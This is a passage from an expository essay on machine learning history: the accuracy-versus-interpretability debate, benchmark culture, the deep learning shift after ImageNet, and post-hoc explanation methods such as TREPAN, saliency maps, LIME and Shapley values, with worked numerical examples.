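The forest has a lower error than the single tree in every row, but the practical gain varies widely. On the digits, which are raw pixels, the tree gets about 343 of 2,007 test pictures wrong and the forest about 124. On the diabetes data, a table with eight columns, the gap is 1.1 points, or about eight patients out of 768, which is less than the standard error of either figure (about 1.5 points). On the shuttle data the forest's error is almost nine times smaller, but that means one mistake instead of nine among 14,500 test cases. The single trees also came from CART,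 so Rudin's objection that its greedy search can miss better trees applies here too.

Breiman graded random forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability, because the combined vote of 100 trees is so hard to follow. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". Friends in biostatistics had told him that doctors would prefer logistic regression because they could interpret it. He thought this was the wrong way to choose a model, because people interpret models to get information, and a more accurate model gives more reliable information.

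Breiman showed how to extract information from a random forest using records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression had an error of 17.4%, and judging by its weights, features 7 and 11 were the most important. But a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives. The random forest's error was 12.3%. To see which features it relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the held-out patients, ran them through the trees again and counted the additional mistakes. Features 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest that used only one of them still had an error of 14.3%.

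This shuffling procedure is a feature attribution, and Breiman published it 15 years before LIME. He recommended a black box together with a post-hoc explanation of it. In his example, the forest's advantage over logistic regression comes to only about eight patients. Two of the paper's four commentators also questioned what "important" meant. Efron noted that feature 19 had turned up almost as often as 12 or 17 in his own repeated analyses of resampled data. If many different models predict equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect, a feature can matter greatly in one and not at all in another.

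The British statistician David Cox objected to relying on test sets. People often want to predict what will happen under new conditions, for instance how many cancers would occur if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Records of current practice contain no such cases, so a good score on those records is weak evidence that a model can predict them. The asthma rule in the pneumonia study raised the same problem. Breiman agreed that such questions call for a model built from scientific knowledge as well as data, but he did not accept that most of the new problems statisticians faced were of this kind.

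### The Fat Scorecard

Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac (now FICO), which had sold credit scorecards since the 1960s, wrote a reply that challenged Breiman on his own terms. The company's analysts first turned raw account records into meaningful characteristics, such as how many times in six months a customer had been more than two months behind. Hoadley took 36 characteristics, cut each into ranges and used logistic regression to set the points for each range. Models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on the test sample, so he kept the smallest, which had 162 point values. He called it the Fat Scorecard because a typical scorecard had only about 15 characteristics.

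The Fat Scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had earlier trained on the same data. Hoadley thought that the hand-built characteristics served the same function as a network's inner layer, except that people had designed them and could name them. The card is long, but a reader can look up one characteristic at a time, and each has about six ranges.

Hoadley gave no error figures and did not claim that the result would hold for every data set. He did have unusually good evidence that the card's advantage over a thinner, traditional scorecard lasted, because the card outperformed it on samples from one, two and three years later. He did not include the network in this comparison.

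Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac's success was an exception, and described a computer scientist at a money management company who used large neural networks to predict stock prices. When Breiman asked how he explained the networks to clients, the scientist said that his group fitted decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed clients the trees: "Keeps them happy!" Breiman concluded that in stock prediction and credit rating, accuracy came first and interpretability was "a secondary goal that can be finessed".

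The clients' trees were surrogate models, and nothing in the story suggests that anyone checked their fidelity. The story also leaves Hoadley's points unanswered. His scorecard had won on accuracy, and he had told Breiman that lenders "really do insist" on functions they can interpret, and that lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve a scorecard before the company could use it. At least in lending, customers paid for interpretable models even though test scores did not measure interpretability.

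### The Netflix Prize

Koch and Peterson mention Netflix among the companies that began to pay for benchmarks in the 2000s. In October 2006 the company, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to the first team that could predict customers' film ratings 10% better than its own system, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings of one to five stars and held back others to score the entries. The metric was the root mean squared error. If a model predicts 3.5, 3 and 4.5 stars for films that a customer rated 4, 2 and 5, the errors are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the score is √((0.25 + 1 + 0.25)/3), or about 0.71. Cinematch scored 0.9525, so the target was about 0.857.

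Teams soon found they could usually lower the error a little by blending in another model. The winner of the first annual progress prize combined 107 models and improved on Cinematch by 8.43%. In 2009 a merger of three teams won the million-dollar prize with a blend of hundreds of models and an error of 0.8567.

Netflix never used the whole winning blend. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, wrote on its blog in 2012 that the company had adopted the two best methods from the first year. Together these scored 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch. The engineers tested some of the later methods but decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running them. The company was also moving to streaming, where star ratings mattered less.

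Netflix's objections concerned cost and timing, not readability. Still, the contest shows how a single metric can lead entrants to build more complex models than the sponsor needs. For contestants, a hundredth model was worth adding if it improved the score in the fourth decimal place, but a company that has to run and repair all hundred would want a larger improvement.

### Doubts about small gains

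Robert Holte questioned the usual test data in 1993, in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*. He took 16 popular data sets, mostly from the Irvine archive, and classified the cases in each with a rule that used a single feature. On most of them, these rules were only a few percentage points less accurate than the decision trees produced by a leading algorithm. Either very simple rules are good enough for many real problems, or the data sets were too easy to be representative. Both possibilities cast doubt on the value of the small improvements researchers had been reporting on these data sets.

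In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), David Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s, with the best published result on each of ten data sets. The old method achieved roughly 85% or more of the best result's improvement over always guessing the most common class. Hand argued that the remaining gain might well disappear in use because populations change after the data are collected, some recorded answers are wrong, and the metric rarely reflects how serious different mistakes are. Any of these problems can outweigh a gain of half a percentage point.

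Small gains may also come from how researchers run their comparisons. Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, since it is easy to choose favourable examples or to put less effort into tuning the "dull old standard". Rudin remembers papers full of tables with tiny improvements that "everyone knew" were a bit suspect. Researchers might have prepared the data slightly differently for some methods, or repeated an experiment until it came out well. A black box that beats a readable model by half a point in such a table may therefore not be the better model.

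### Why researchers kept the system

Despite these faults, benchmarks could persuade sceptics. Breiman went to his first neural network conference in 1992 expecting hype, but he came away convinced because in talk after talk the networks had lower test errors than anything he had seen. Benchmarks also opened the field to outsiders, since a contest winner did not need a famous supervisor. Feigenbaum recalled that under DARPA's earlier system, the students of a few founders were "in" and everyone else was out.

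Moritz Hardt makes the most careful defence of benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He lists the standard criticisms, among them narrow goals, gaming, bias and the advantage to big companies, and accepts them all. Researchers also went against statistical theory by putting test data on the internet and testing on it thousands of times instead of locking it away. "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did," Hardt writes of benchmarks. His explanation is that rankings carry over from one data set to another even though scores do not.

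The evidence comes largely from ImageNet, the image-recognition contest. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a study in which researchers rebuilt the contest's test set by following the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The ranking also held when another group trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection assembled from noisy web data.

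This is good evidence that researchers who climbed the ImageNet leaderboard were making real progress on image recognition, but it is weaker support for rankings elsewhere. Successive image models often differed by large margins, whereas the gap between the tree and the forest on the diabetes data was smaller than the sampling error, so a new sample of patients could easily reverse their ranking.

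Hardt thinks that rankings of language models are less dependable. These models train on huge amounts of web text, and outsiders cannot tell whether a model has already seen material like the test. He suggests training every model on the same task data before comparing them. Many current benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

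### What a score can support

Freiesleben and Zezulka ask what else must be true for a score to justify a particular conclusion. A researcher needs the three sampling conditions to infer that a model will do well on similar cases. Inferring that it is good at image classification in general also requires evidence from other data sets and an argument that the chosen categories represent the task. This broader conclusion is hard to justify with the ImageNet metric, which counted an answer as correct if any of five guesses matched the label, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" got full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

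Using a model to make decisions adds further requirements. The decision rule has to reflect the real costs and benefits, treat groups fairly and avoid harming the wider system. The pneumonia network's high score did not guarantee that any of these further requirements were met.

Other recent critics focus more on who chooses the tests. A count published by AIhub found that about 12 of around 400 institutions had created the data sets that account for at least half of all data set use in machine learning. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that developers highlight for their models. Many are presented as broad measures of knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics, and the paper concludes that they serve market positioning more than measurement. *Benchmarking Is Broken*, a 2025 position paper, calls for a single, continually updated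 system with quality controls like those of major human examinations. Such controls would make accuracy scores more trustworthy, but the scores still wouldn't measure how readable a model is.

In the position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that chasing a score makes it harder to learn why a method works. If a group changes the architecture, data and training recipe together, a better score does not show which change helped or whether two of them cancelled each other out. Reviewers also tend to take size and complexity as signs of depth. Diaz-Rodriguez wants researchers to state what their idea predicts about a model's behaviour and then design a small experiment to test that prediction.

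Lotfi and colleagues doubt that a benchmark for interpretability would work the way benchmarks did for accuracy. The correct label for a picture of a dog doesn't depend on who evaluates the model, but people have to agree on what counts as interpretable before anyone can score it. Nobody has yet shown that a high score on such a test would correspond to real progress. New kinds of interpretable models also have to compete with methods tuned for years on existing benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues propose publication venues for work that has no comparable score, and longer funding for ideas that do not yet outperform existing methods.

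## How deep learning displaced other models after 2012

The ImageNet benchmark turned most researchers to neural networks. People recruited online sorted its more than 14 million pictures into over 20,000 categories. For an annual contest that began in 2010, the organisers chose 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. In 2012 a deep neural network, one with many layers, won by almost twice the margin of either previous winner.

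### A ten-point gap

The network was named AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it at the University of Toronto with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. It had 60 million adjustable numbers, and they trained it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games. According to the organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), AlexNet missed 16.4% of the test pictures and the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, missed 26.2%. Many accounts give 15.3% for AlexNet, which the team reached only by using extra training pictures. With 100,000 test pictures, the sampling error of either score is below 0.15 percentage points, too small to explain the gap.

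| Year | Winner | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Hand-designed features | 25.8 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai (deep networks) | 11.7 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (deep network) | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet (deep network) | 3.57 |
| 2017 | SENet (deep network) | 2.25 |

Other teams switched to deep networks almost at once. The contest drew 24 teams in 2013, more than in its first three years combined, and the vast majority of entries used them. In 2015 the winners' error fell below that of a trained person, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts at about 5% on this task.

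The models that AlexNet beat were also unreadable. The Tokyo team started from hand-designed features that described patterns of brightness around points in a picture. It condensed these into long lists of numbers called Fisher vectors and passed the lists to linear classifiers. An engineer could explain what each step computed, but nobody could make sense of all the weights in the result. Readable models such as rule lists and scorecards had never been serious candidates for this contest.

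### Speech recognition

Speech recognition changed at about the same time, and its older models were also already opaque. They descended from the hidden Markov models that had won DARPA's contests in the 1980s, and used mixtures of bell curves to judge how well a slice of sound fitted each state. One strong system for Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, had 29 million parameters.

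Speech researchers kept the Markov model and replaced the bell curves with a seven-layer network. With the same 309 hours of training speech, the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. The older method needed about 2,000 hours of speech and several passes over each recording to reach 18.6%. The gain varied by task. With 24 hours of spoken web searches for training, the share of searches transcribed with a mistake fell from 36.2% to 30.4%. With 50 hours of broadcast news, the word error rate fell only from 18.8% to 17.5%.

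Nearly all leading speech recognisers relied on deep neural networks by the time *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Maas, Qi and colleagues, 2014) compared designs for them. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reports that its system had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard conversations, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. On calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3% respectively.

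### Features that nobody designed

These networks learn their own features. For example, a first-layer unit might give the left of two neighbouring pixels a weight of −1 and the right one a weight of +1. If their brightness values are 20 and 200, the weighted sum is 180, and if both are 200, it is 0, so the unit responds to a vertical edge. Units in the next layer add up such responses and may react to corners or stripes, which later layers combine into larger shapes. The last layer turns the responses into a score for each of the 1,000 categories.

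Training sets these weights automatically. They start as random numbers, so the network's first guesses are random. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the mistakes to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Training then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for many batches of pictures. The trained network contains whatever features helped to reduce the error.

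A step in a decision tree such as "more than 3 prior offences?" has a clear meaning because someone defined and counted prior offences before training began. A weight of 0.3 between a unit in a network's fourth layer and one in its fifth has no such predefined meaning. Its effect depends on what the two units respond to, which in turn depends on thousands of other weights. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so looking at one every second without a break would take almost two years.

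People can sometimes work out what a network's weights mean after training. Bau recalls that "Learning representations by back-propagating errors", a famous 1986 paper, described a network trained to recognise symmetrical rows of pixels and explained from its weights how it did so. But the researchers had to discover the network's method, whereas the builder of a decision tree knows from the start what each question means.

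Letting the network learn its own features improved accuracy. Engineers had long given speech recognisers a compact summary of the sound spectrum, which suited the bell curves used to model speech sounds. When researchers gave networks a less processed version, the best error rate in recognising individual speech sounds fell from 22.4% to 20.7% on a standard test, apparently because the summary had left out useful information.

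Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, describe how learning from raw inputs removed the need to build new features for each problem and reduced the need for subject experts. A team that lets a network build the features saves a lot of time, but unlike the analysts behind Hoadley's Fat Scorecard, it cannot tell a lender what each feature means.

### How one win changed the tests

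AlexNet's score gave vision researchers a good reason to take up deep networks, but earlier deep networks had won contests without leading researchers to do so. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's group won four computer vision competitions with deep networks between May 2011 and 20 September 2012, ten days before the ImageNet contest.

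According to Dotan and Milli, researchers who commit to one type of model pick problems on which it might succeed, look for ways to improve it, and build up the resources it needs. Deep networks need large data sets, a lot of computing power, and specialised chips and software. Support vector machines and linear models can often do better when data are scarce.

The result of comparing two types of model depends on the conditions, such as the amount of training data. Suppose model A's error falls from 20% after 1,000 training examples to 15% after a million, while model B's falls from 35% to 5%. Model A is better with 1,000 examples, but model B is better with a million. Both comparisons may be fair, but someone has to decide which conditions matter.

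According to Dotan and Milli, ImageNet shifted that decision towards large data sets. Its predecessor, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and 19,737 pictures in 2010, while the first ImageNet contest had 1,000 categories and 74 times as many pictures. When Jia Deng and colleagues presented ImageNet in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of objects before they could recognise one. After 2012 many researchers took for granted that more data and computing power would improve results. AlexNet's builders wrote that they could improve theirs "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the computing used for leading results had doubled about every two years before 2012 and every three to four months since.

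Dotan and Milli conclude that the rise of deep learning was partly self-reinforcing. As more researchers adopted neural networks, more of them tested models with abundant data and computing power, which made networks look even better. They add that such tests have political effects because they favour organisations that can afford the machines and collect data about people. Preferring accuracy to interpretability also involves a value judgement.

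This argument does not show that the 2012 result was an artefact of the data set. The organisers had chosen a large data set before any deep network entered, and teams with hand-designed features won on it twice. Networks could also succeed with less data, and 24 hours of speech was enough for them to beat the older method at recognising spoken web searches. The argument is stronger for what followed, when researchers took success with images as a sign that networks would succeed almost everywhere, although networks were still weak at causal and logical reasoning.

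### Chips, software and money

Most of the ideas behind AlexNet were decades old. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) traces backpropagation to the 1960s and its use in convolutional networks, AlexNet's layered design, to 1989. She argues that deep networks could not succeed until suitable computers existed. She says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

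A layer of 2,048 units with 2,048 inputs needs about 4.2 million multiplications each time it runs. The ordinary processors of the time worked through instructions largely in sequence and fetched numbers from memory through a narrow channel. But the sums within a layer don't depend on each other, so a GPU, which has many simple processors, can compute many of them at once. Hooker compares two projects that tackled the same task of recognising cats. One used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012, and the other used only two cores and four GPUs a year later.

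Earlier software had favoured readable systems. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited the if-then rules of expert systems but were awkward for writing neural networks. Hooker thinks that rule-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because of these languages.

Companies then built tools for neural networks. Google developed TensorFlow and Facebook developed PyTorch, which carry out backpropagation automatically, and Nvidia advertised a GPU as the fastest for training deep networks. Hooker reports that a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for models that customers already use. Capsule networks, an unusual design meant to cope better with rotated objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. Companies also competed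 for researchers, and Google hired all three of AlexNet's builders in 2013. Well-paid jobs gave students another reason to learn deep learning, though it is hard to separate the effect of salaries from that of the method's results.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also influence hardware, such as by writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says the hardware lottery speeds up work on methods that fit current machines but can delay better methods that do not.

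Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. GPUs alone did not decide the ImageNet contest, since one team had already trained a support vector machine on a GPU for its 2011 entry. Her argument also applies only weakly to readable models. Better hardware helps explain why deep networks took off around 2012 and not in 1990, but no hardware would have made scorecards useful for classifying images from pixels.

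### The case that networks simply worked better

A simpler explanation is that deep networks solved problems people cared about, with gains that fashion and convenient hardware cannot account for. On recordings from Google's voice input service, a deep network reduced the word error rate from 16.0% to 12.3%, a practical benefit to people dictating messages. Three speech groups found gains on five tasks, and errors on ImageNet kept falling for five years after AlexNet.

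Performance best explains the switch where the inputs are raw data and people mainly want a correct answer. Dotan and Milli better explain why AlexNet had more influence than the four earlier wins, and Hooker better explains why networks succeeded when they did. The tools that industry built help explain why later researchers stayed with networks even when they had no strong reason to prefer them. In Bau's account, researchers realised in 2012 that they could make big gains by accepting models whose inner variables nobody had designed to be interpretable. That was true for images, but the ImageNet results were no evidence that hospitals and lenders would gain as much on tables of named columns.

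### Who switched and what remained

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. They tracked these researchers until 2022, using a text-comparison model to score from 0 to 100 how closely each researcher's new papers at the conferences resembled their earlier ones.

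The most prolific authors changed their work least. An additional paper in the previous year was associated with a similarity score about 3 points higher, while earlier citations made little difference. Long-standing teams also changed more slowly. After 2013, authors with similarity scores ten points higher published about 0.28 more papers a year, but their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. This citation gap was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. Bao and colleagues attribute about a fifth of it to the declining popularity of older topics.

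The effect is small, and in a comparison of matched pairs of researchers, the difference in citations was not statistically significant. The score also measures distance from an author's own past work, so someone who had always worked on neural networks and continued to do so would count as persistent. Still, the results suggest that productive researchers had a reason to keep working on the same topics, since they published fewer papers when they changed direction. Other members of the group stopped appearing at the two conferences, although some decline is inevitable in a sample of people who published before 2013.

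In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched titles and abstracts from 1990 to 2025, across all fields of science, for 255 techniques and found 4.9 million papers that mentioned at least one. Deep learning grew steeply across fields after 2015. Linear and logistic regression have been losing share since 2016, but so have less interpretable methods such as genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by repeated variation and selection. Even convolutional networks began to lose share after 2021, as researchers turned to newer designs and large language models.

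Regression's use can grow even as its share of papers falls. If the number of papers triples while regression's share halves, 50% more papers mention it. Over the whole period, logistic regression was the most common technique, appearing in 11% of the papers, compared with 7% for neural networks and 4% for deep learning. But abstracts are an imperfect guide, because authors may not mention a routine regression, or may mention one only as the baseline that their neural network beat.

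Regression persists especially in medicine, although its share has shrunk there too. Méndez Isla and colleagues attribute this to a tradition of requiring transparent explanations. Another reason may be that medical researchers often want to know how strongly a factor such as smoking is associated with a disease, which a regression weight estimates directly. Paper counts don't show how much either reason contributes. The evidence on the social sciences is mixed. A comparison of the periods before and after 2015 shows that regression roughly held its share, but the yearly figures show a pronounced decline.

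Since 2022 the fastest growth has been in large language models, many of which scientists can use only through a company's service. A researcher who trained a convolutional network in 2018 could report its training data and publish its weights. A researcher using a commercial language model controls the prompt but usually cannot inspect the training data or the weights. The model is therefore a black box in both of Rudin's senses, because it is too complicated to follow and it is secret.

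## How explanations of a finished model are computed

Researchers were writing programs to explain trained neural networks more than twenty years before AlexNet. Many of these programs used rule extraction, which turns a trained network into if-then rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers that proposed such methods, the earliest from 1988. By 1996 the subject had its own workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS).

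### Extracting rules from a network

Early networks often predicted better than decision trees, but users couldn't type WHY and see a rule, as doctors could with MYCIN. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some ability to provide explanations. Diederich (2008) restated the survey's reasons for extracting rules in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*. Besides reassuring users, the rules might help engineers compare a network in a power plant with its specification, or help an expert predict when it would fail.

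Some extraction programs write a rule for each unit of the network. For example, a unit might receive three yes-or-no inputs, give each a weight of 4 and become active when the total exceeds 7. One "yes" gives a total of 4 and two give 8, so the rule is "active if at least 2 of the 3 inputs are yes". The program then combines the rules for all the units into rules that lead from the network's inputs to its output. These describe the network's own calculation if every unit is close to fully on or fully off. But the basic search tries combinations of inputs, and their number grows quickly, reaching about a million for 20 yes-or-no inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most extraction methods suit only networks with few layers.

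Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this search by never looking inside the network. Their program, TREPAN, runs the training cases through the network and replaces the recorded outcomes with the network's predictions. It then grows a decision tree on those predictions. CART has few training cases left near the bottom of a tree, but TREPAN can generate more. It draws random feature values that fit the answers to all the questions higher up the branch, then gets the network's predictions for these artificial cases. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

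TREPAN first extends the tree where doing so could most increase its fidelity to the network. It calculates each branch's priority by multiplying the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. If 20% of cases reach a branch and the two disagree on 10% of them, its priority is 0.02. TREPAN would first extend a branch that 5% of cases reach, with disagreement on half of them, because its priority is 0.025. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions to keep them readable. They compared the results with trees that C4.5, an algorithm similar to CART, had learned directly from the data.

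| Task | Network accuracy (%) | C4.5 accuracy (%) | TREPAN accuracy (%) | TREPAN fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Party from votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On the protein-coding task, its tree had 10 questions and C4.5's had 155. A hospital could therefore have considered replacing the network with the heart disease tree, which was 2.7 points less accurate. TREPAN's trees are less dependable as explanations of the networks, because they approximate a network's answers but not how it arrives at them. On the promoter task, the tree disagreed with the network in one case out of seven, and a reader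 who has only the tree cannot tell which cases those are.

Fidelity, like accuracy, needs to be tested on new cases. Diederich fitted a decision tree to the outputs of a support vector machine that sorted business news by emotional tone. The tree's outputs differed from the machine's on 1.7% of the 120 articles used to fit it, but on 13.3% in cross-validation, which holds out some of the articles each time. Only eight articles belonged to the target emotion, so a tree that always predicted "other emotion" would have differed on only 6.7%.

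### Shuffling one column

Scrambling one column and counting the extra errors, now usually called permutation importance, also predates deep learning. In *Random Forests*, Breiman tried it on the hepatitis records and on the records of 435 members of Congress, where the forest had to predict each member's party from 16 votes. Scrambling one vote tripled the error. A forest that used only that vote had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16. That vote was probably the one on freezing doctors' fees, which Craven and Shavlik had removed from the same data set to make the task harder.

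In the diabetes data, scrambling column 2 raised errors by far the most, followed by scrambling column 8. But a forest with column 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, and adding column 8 lowered it only to 29.4%, while adding column 6 instead, which ranked third, lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman explained that column 8 repeats some of the information in column 2. If two columns are identical, the trees use each about equally often, so scrambling either one raises errors even though a new forest could be about as accurate without it.

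A permutation score measures how much one trained model relies on a column, averaged over a data set. It doesn't show whether a retrained model would need the column, and it doesn't explain the prediction for any individual patient.

### Heat maps for pictures

Shuffling works poorly on photographs because no single pixel means much alone. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, instead computed a saliency map, a picture of how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel. The inputs are a trained network, a photograph and a category such as "dog". The weights now stay fixed, and backpropagation calculates how each pixel affects the score for "dog":

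saliency of a pixel = max over colours of |∂S/∂I|

S is the network's score for the category, and I is the pixel's brightness in red, green or blue. The derivative of S with respect to I is the rate at which the score changes as the brightness increases. A single backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. For each pixel, the program ignores the signs of the three color derivatives and keeps the largest value. It then draws these values as a map.

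Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, although their network had learned only from category labels, not object positions. They drew boxes around the regions that the maps highlighted, with an error of 46.4%. The winner, whose training data did include positions, had an error of 29.9%. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are, but a map that covers the dog may still not show what made the network answer "dog".

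Sensitivity also differs from contribution. A saliency map identifies the pixels where a small change would affect the score most, and these may not be the pixels that contribute most to it. Suppose a score rises with a pixel's brightness up to 100 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 200 the derivative is zero, so the pixel looks irrelevant on the map, although blacking it out would lower the score. Measuring the effect of removing part of a picture requires actually removing it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) did this by covering one area at a time, which requires running the network again for every position of the cover.

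Another weakness of pixel maps is that the map for "cat" and the map for "dog" can look nearly the same when both animals are in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, got clearly different maps by using the network's last convolutional layer. This layer contains many small grids, often 14 by 14 cells, and each grid records where in the picture some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the "cat" score with respect to every cell of a grid and averages these derivatives into one weight for the grid. It then adds up the weighted grids, replaces negative totals with zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph:

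heat = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Aₖ is grid k and αₖ is its weight. If two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with activations of 4 and 1 gets a heat of 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with activations of 0 and 5 comes to −1, which is set to 0.

The heat map shows roughly where the evidence for a category lies, but not what that evidence is. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a coarse highlighted region over a cat leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They multiplied the heat map by a fine-grained pixel map to bring out details such as stripes and pointed ears. A person must still guess which of those details the network used, and whether it used their shape or texture.

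### A small model around one prediction

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", works on text and tables as well as pictures. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reasoned in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a simple model cannot imitate a complicated one everywhere but may do so near a single case. LIME therefore fits a new surrogate for each prediction, while TREPAN's tree is a surrogate for the whole network.

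LIME first divides the case into parts that it can switch off, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels. It creates thousands of variants with random parts missing and records the black box's output for each. Variants closer to the original get more weight. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the outputs and returns its largest weights as the explanation. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

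Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, z is a variant and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice the penalty is a cap on the number of features, often ten. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

For example, suppose a network uses two features to assess a loan applicant and gives her a 0.9 risk of default. Turning a feature "off" means replacing her value for it with that of a typical borrower.

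| A: recent credit inquiry | B: low external risk estimate | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.2 |
| on | off | 0.5 |
| off | on | 0.3 |
| on | on | 0.9 |

If the full case has a weight of 1, the cases with one feature off ½ each, and the case with both off ¼, the best-fitting linear model gives A a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of 0.3. With a smaller σ, the fit concentrates on the cases nearest to hers, and the weights of A and B move towards 0.6 and 0.4, which are the drops in risk from switching off each feature alone. The applicant and the network stay the same, so the change comes entirely from σ, a setting of the explanation program. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation introduces its own uncertainty.

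Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages, but for one message LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words by hand, scored lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy alone would have meant picking the worse classifier.

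People without machine learning training usually picked the better classifier after seeing explanations of a few messages. They also did well with explanations from a simpler procedure, so the experiment is stronger evidence for examining individual predictions than for LIME in particular. In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted it at first, and three did after seeing the patches LIME highlighted. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Because the researchers had planted an easily visible fault, the test does not measure how often people would find an unknown one.

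LIME shows which parts of a case push the prediction up or down among similar cases. The weights it gives those parts may not hold for another case. It also can't show the effect of anything other than the parts it switches on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the presence or absence of image patches can't explain why a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is in every patch.

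### Shapley values and SHAP

In the loan example, LIME's weights add up to 0.8, but the gap between the applicant's risk and the baseline of 0.2 is 0.7. Shapley values always add up to the gap. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. When Shapley values are used to explain a model's prediction, the features are the players and the gap is the payout.

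The method switches the features on one at a time, credits each with the change it causes, and averages over every possible order. If A comes first, it raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.5 and earns 0.3, and B then raises it to 0.9 and earns 0.4. If B comes first, it earns 0.1 and A earns 0.6. A's average is (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45 and B's is (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25, which sum to 0.7. The general formula is

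φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

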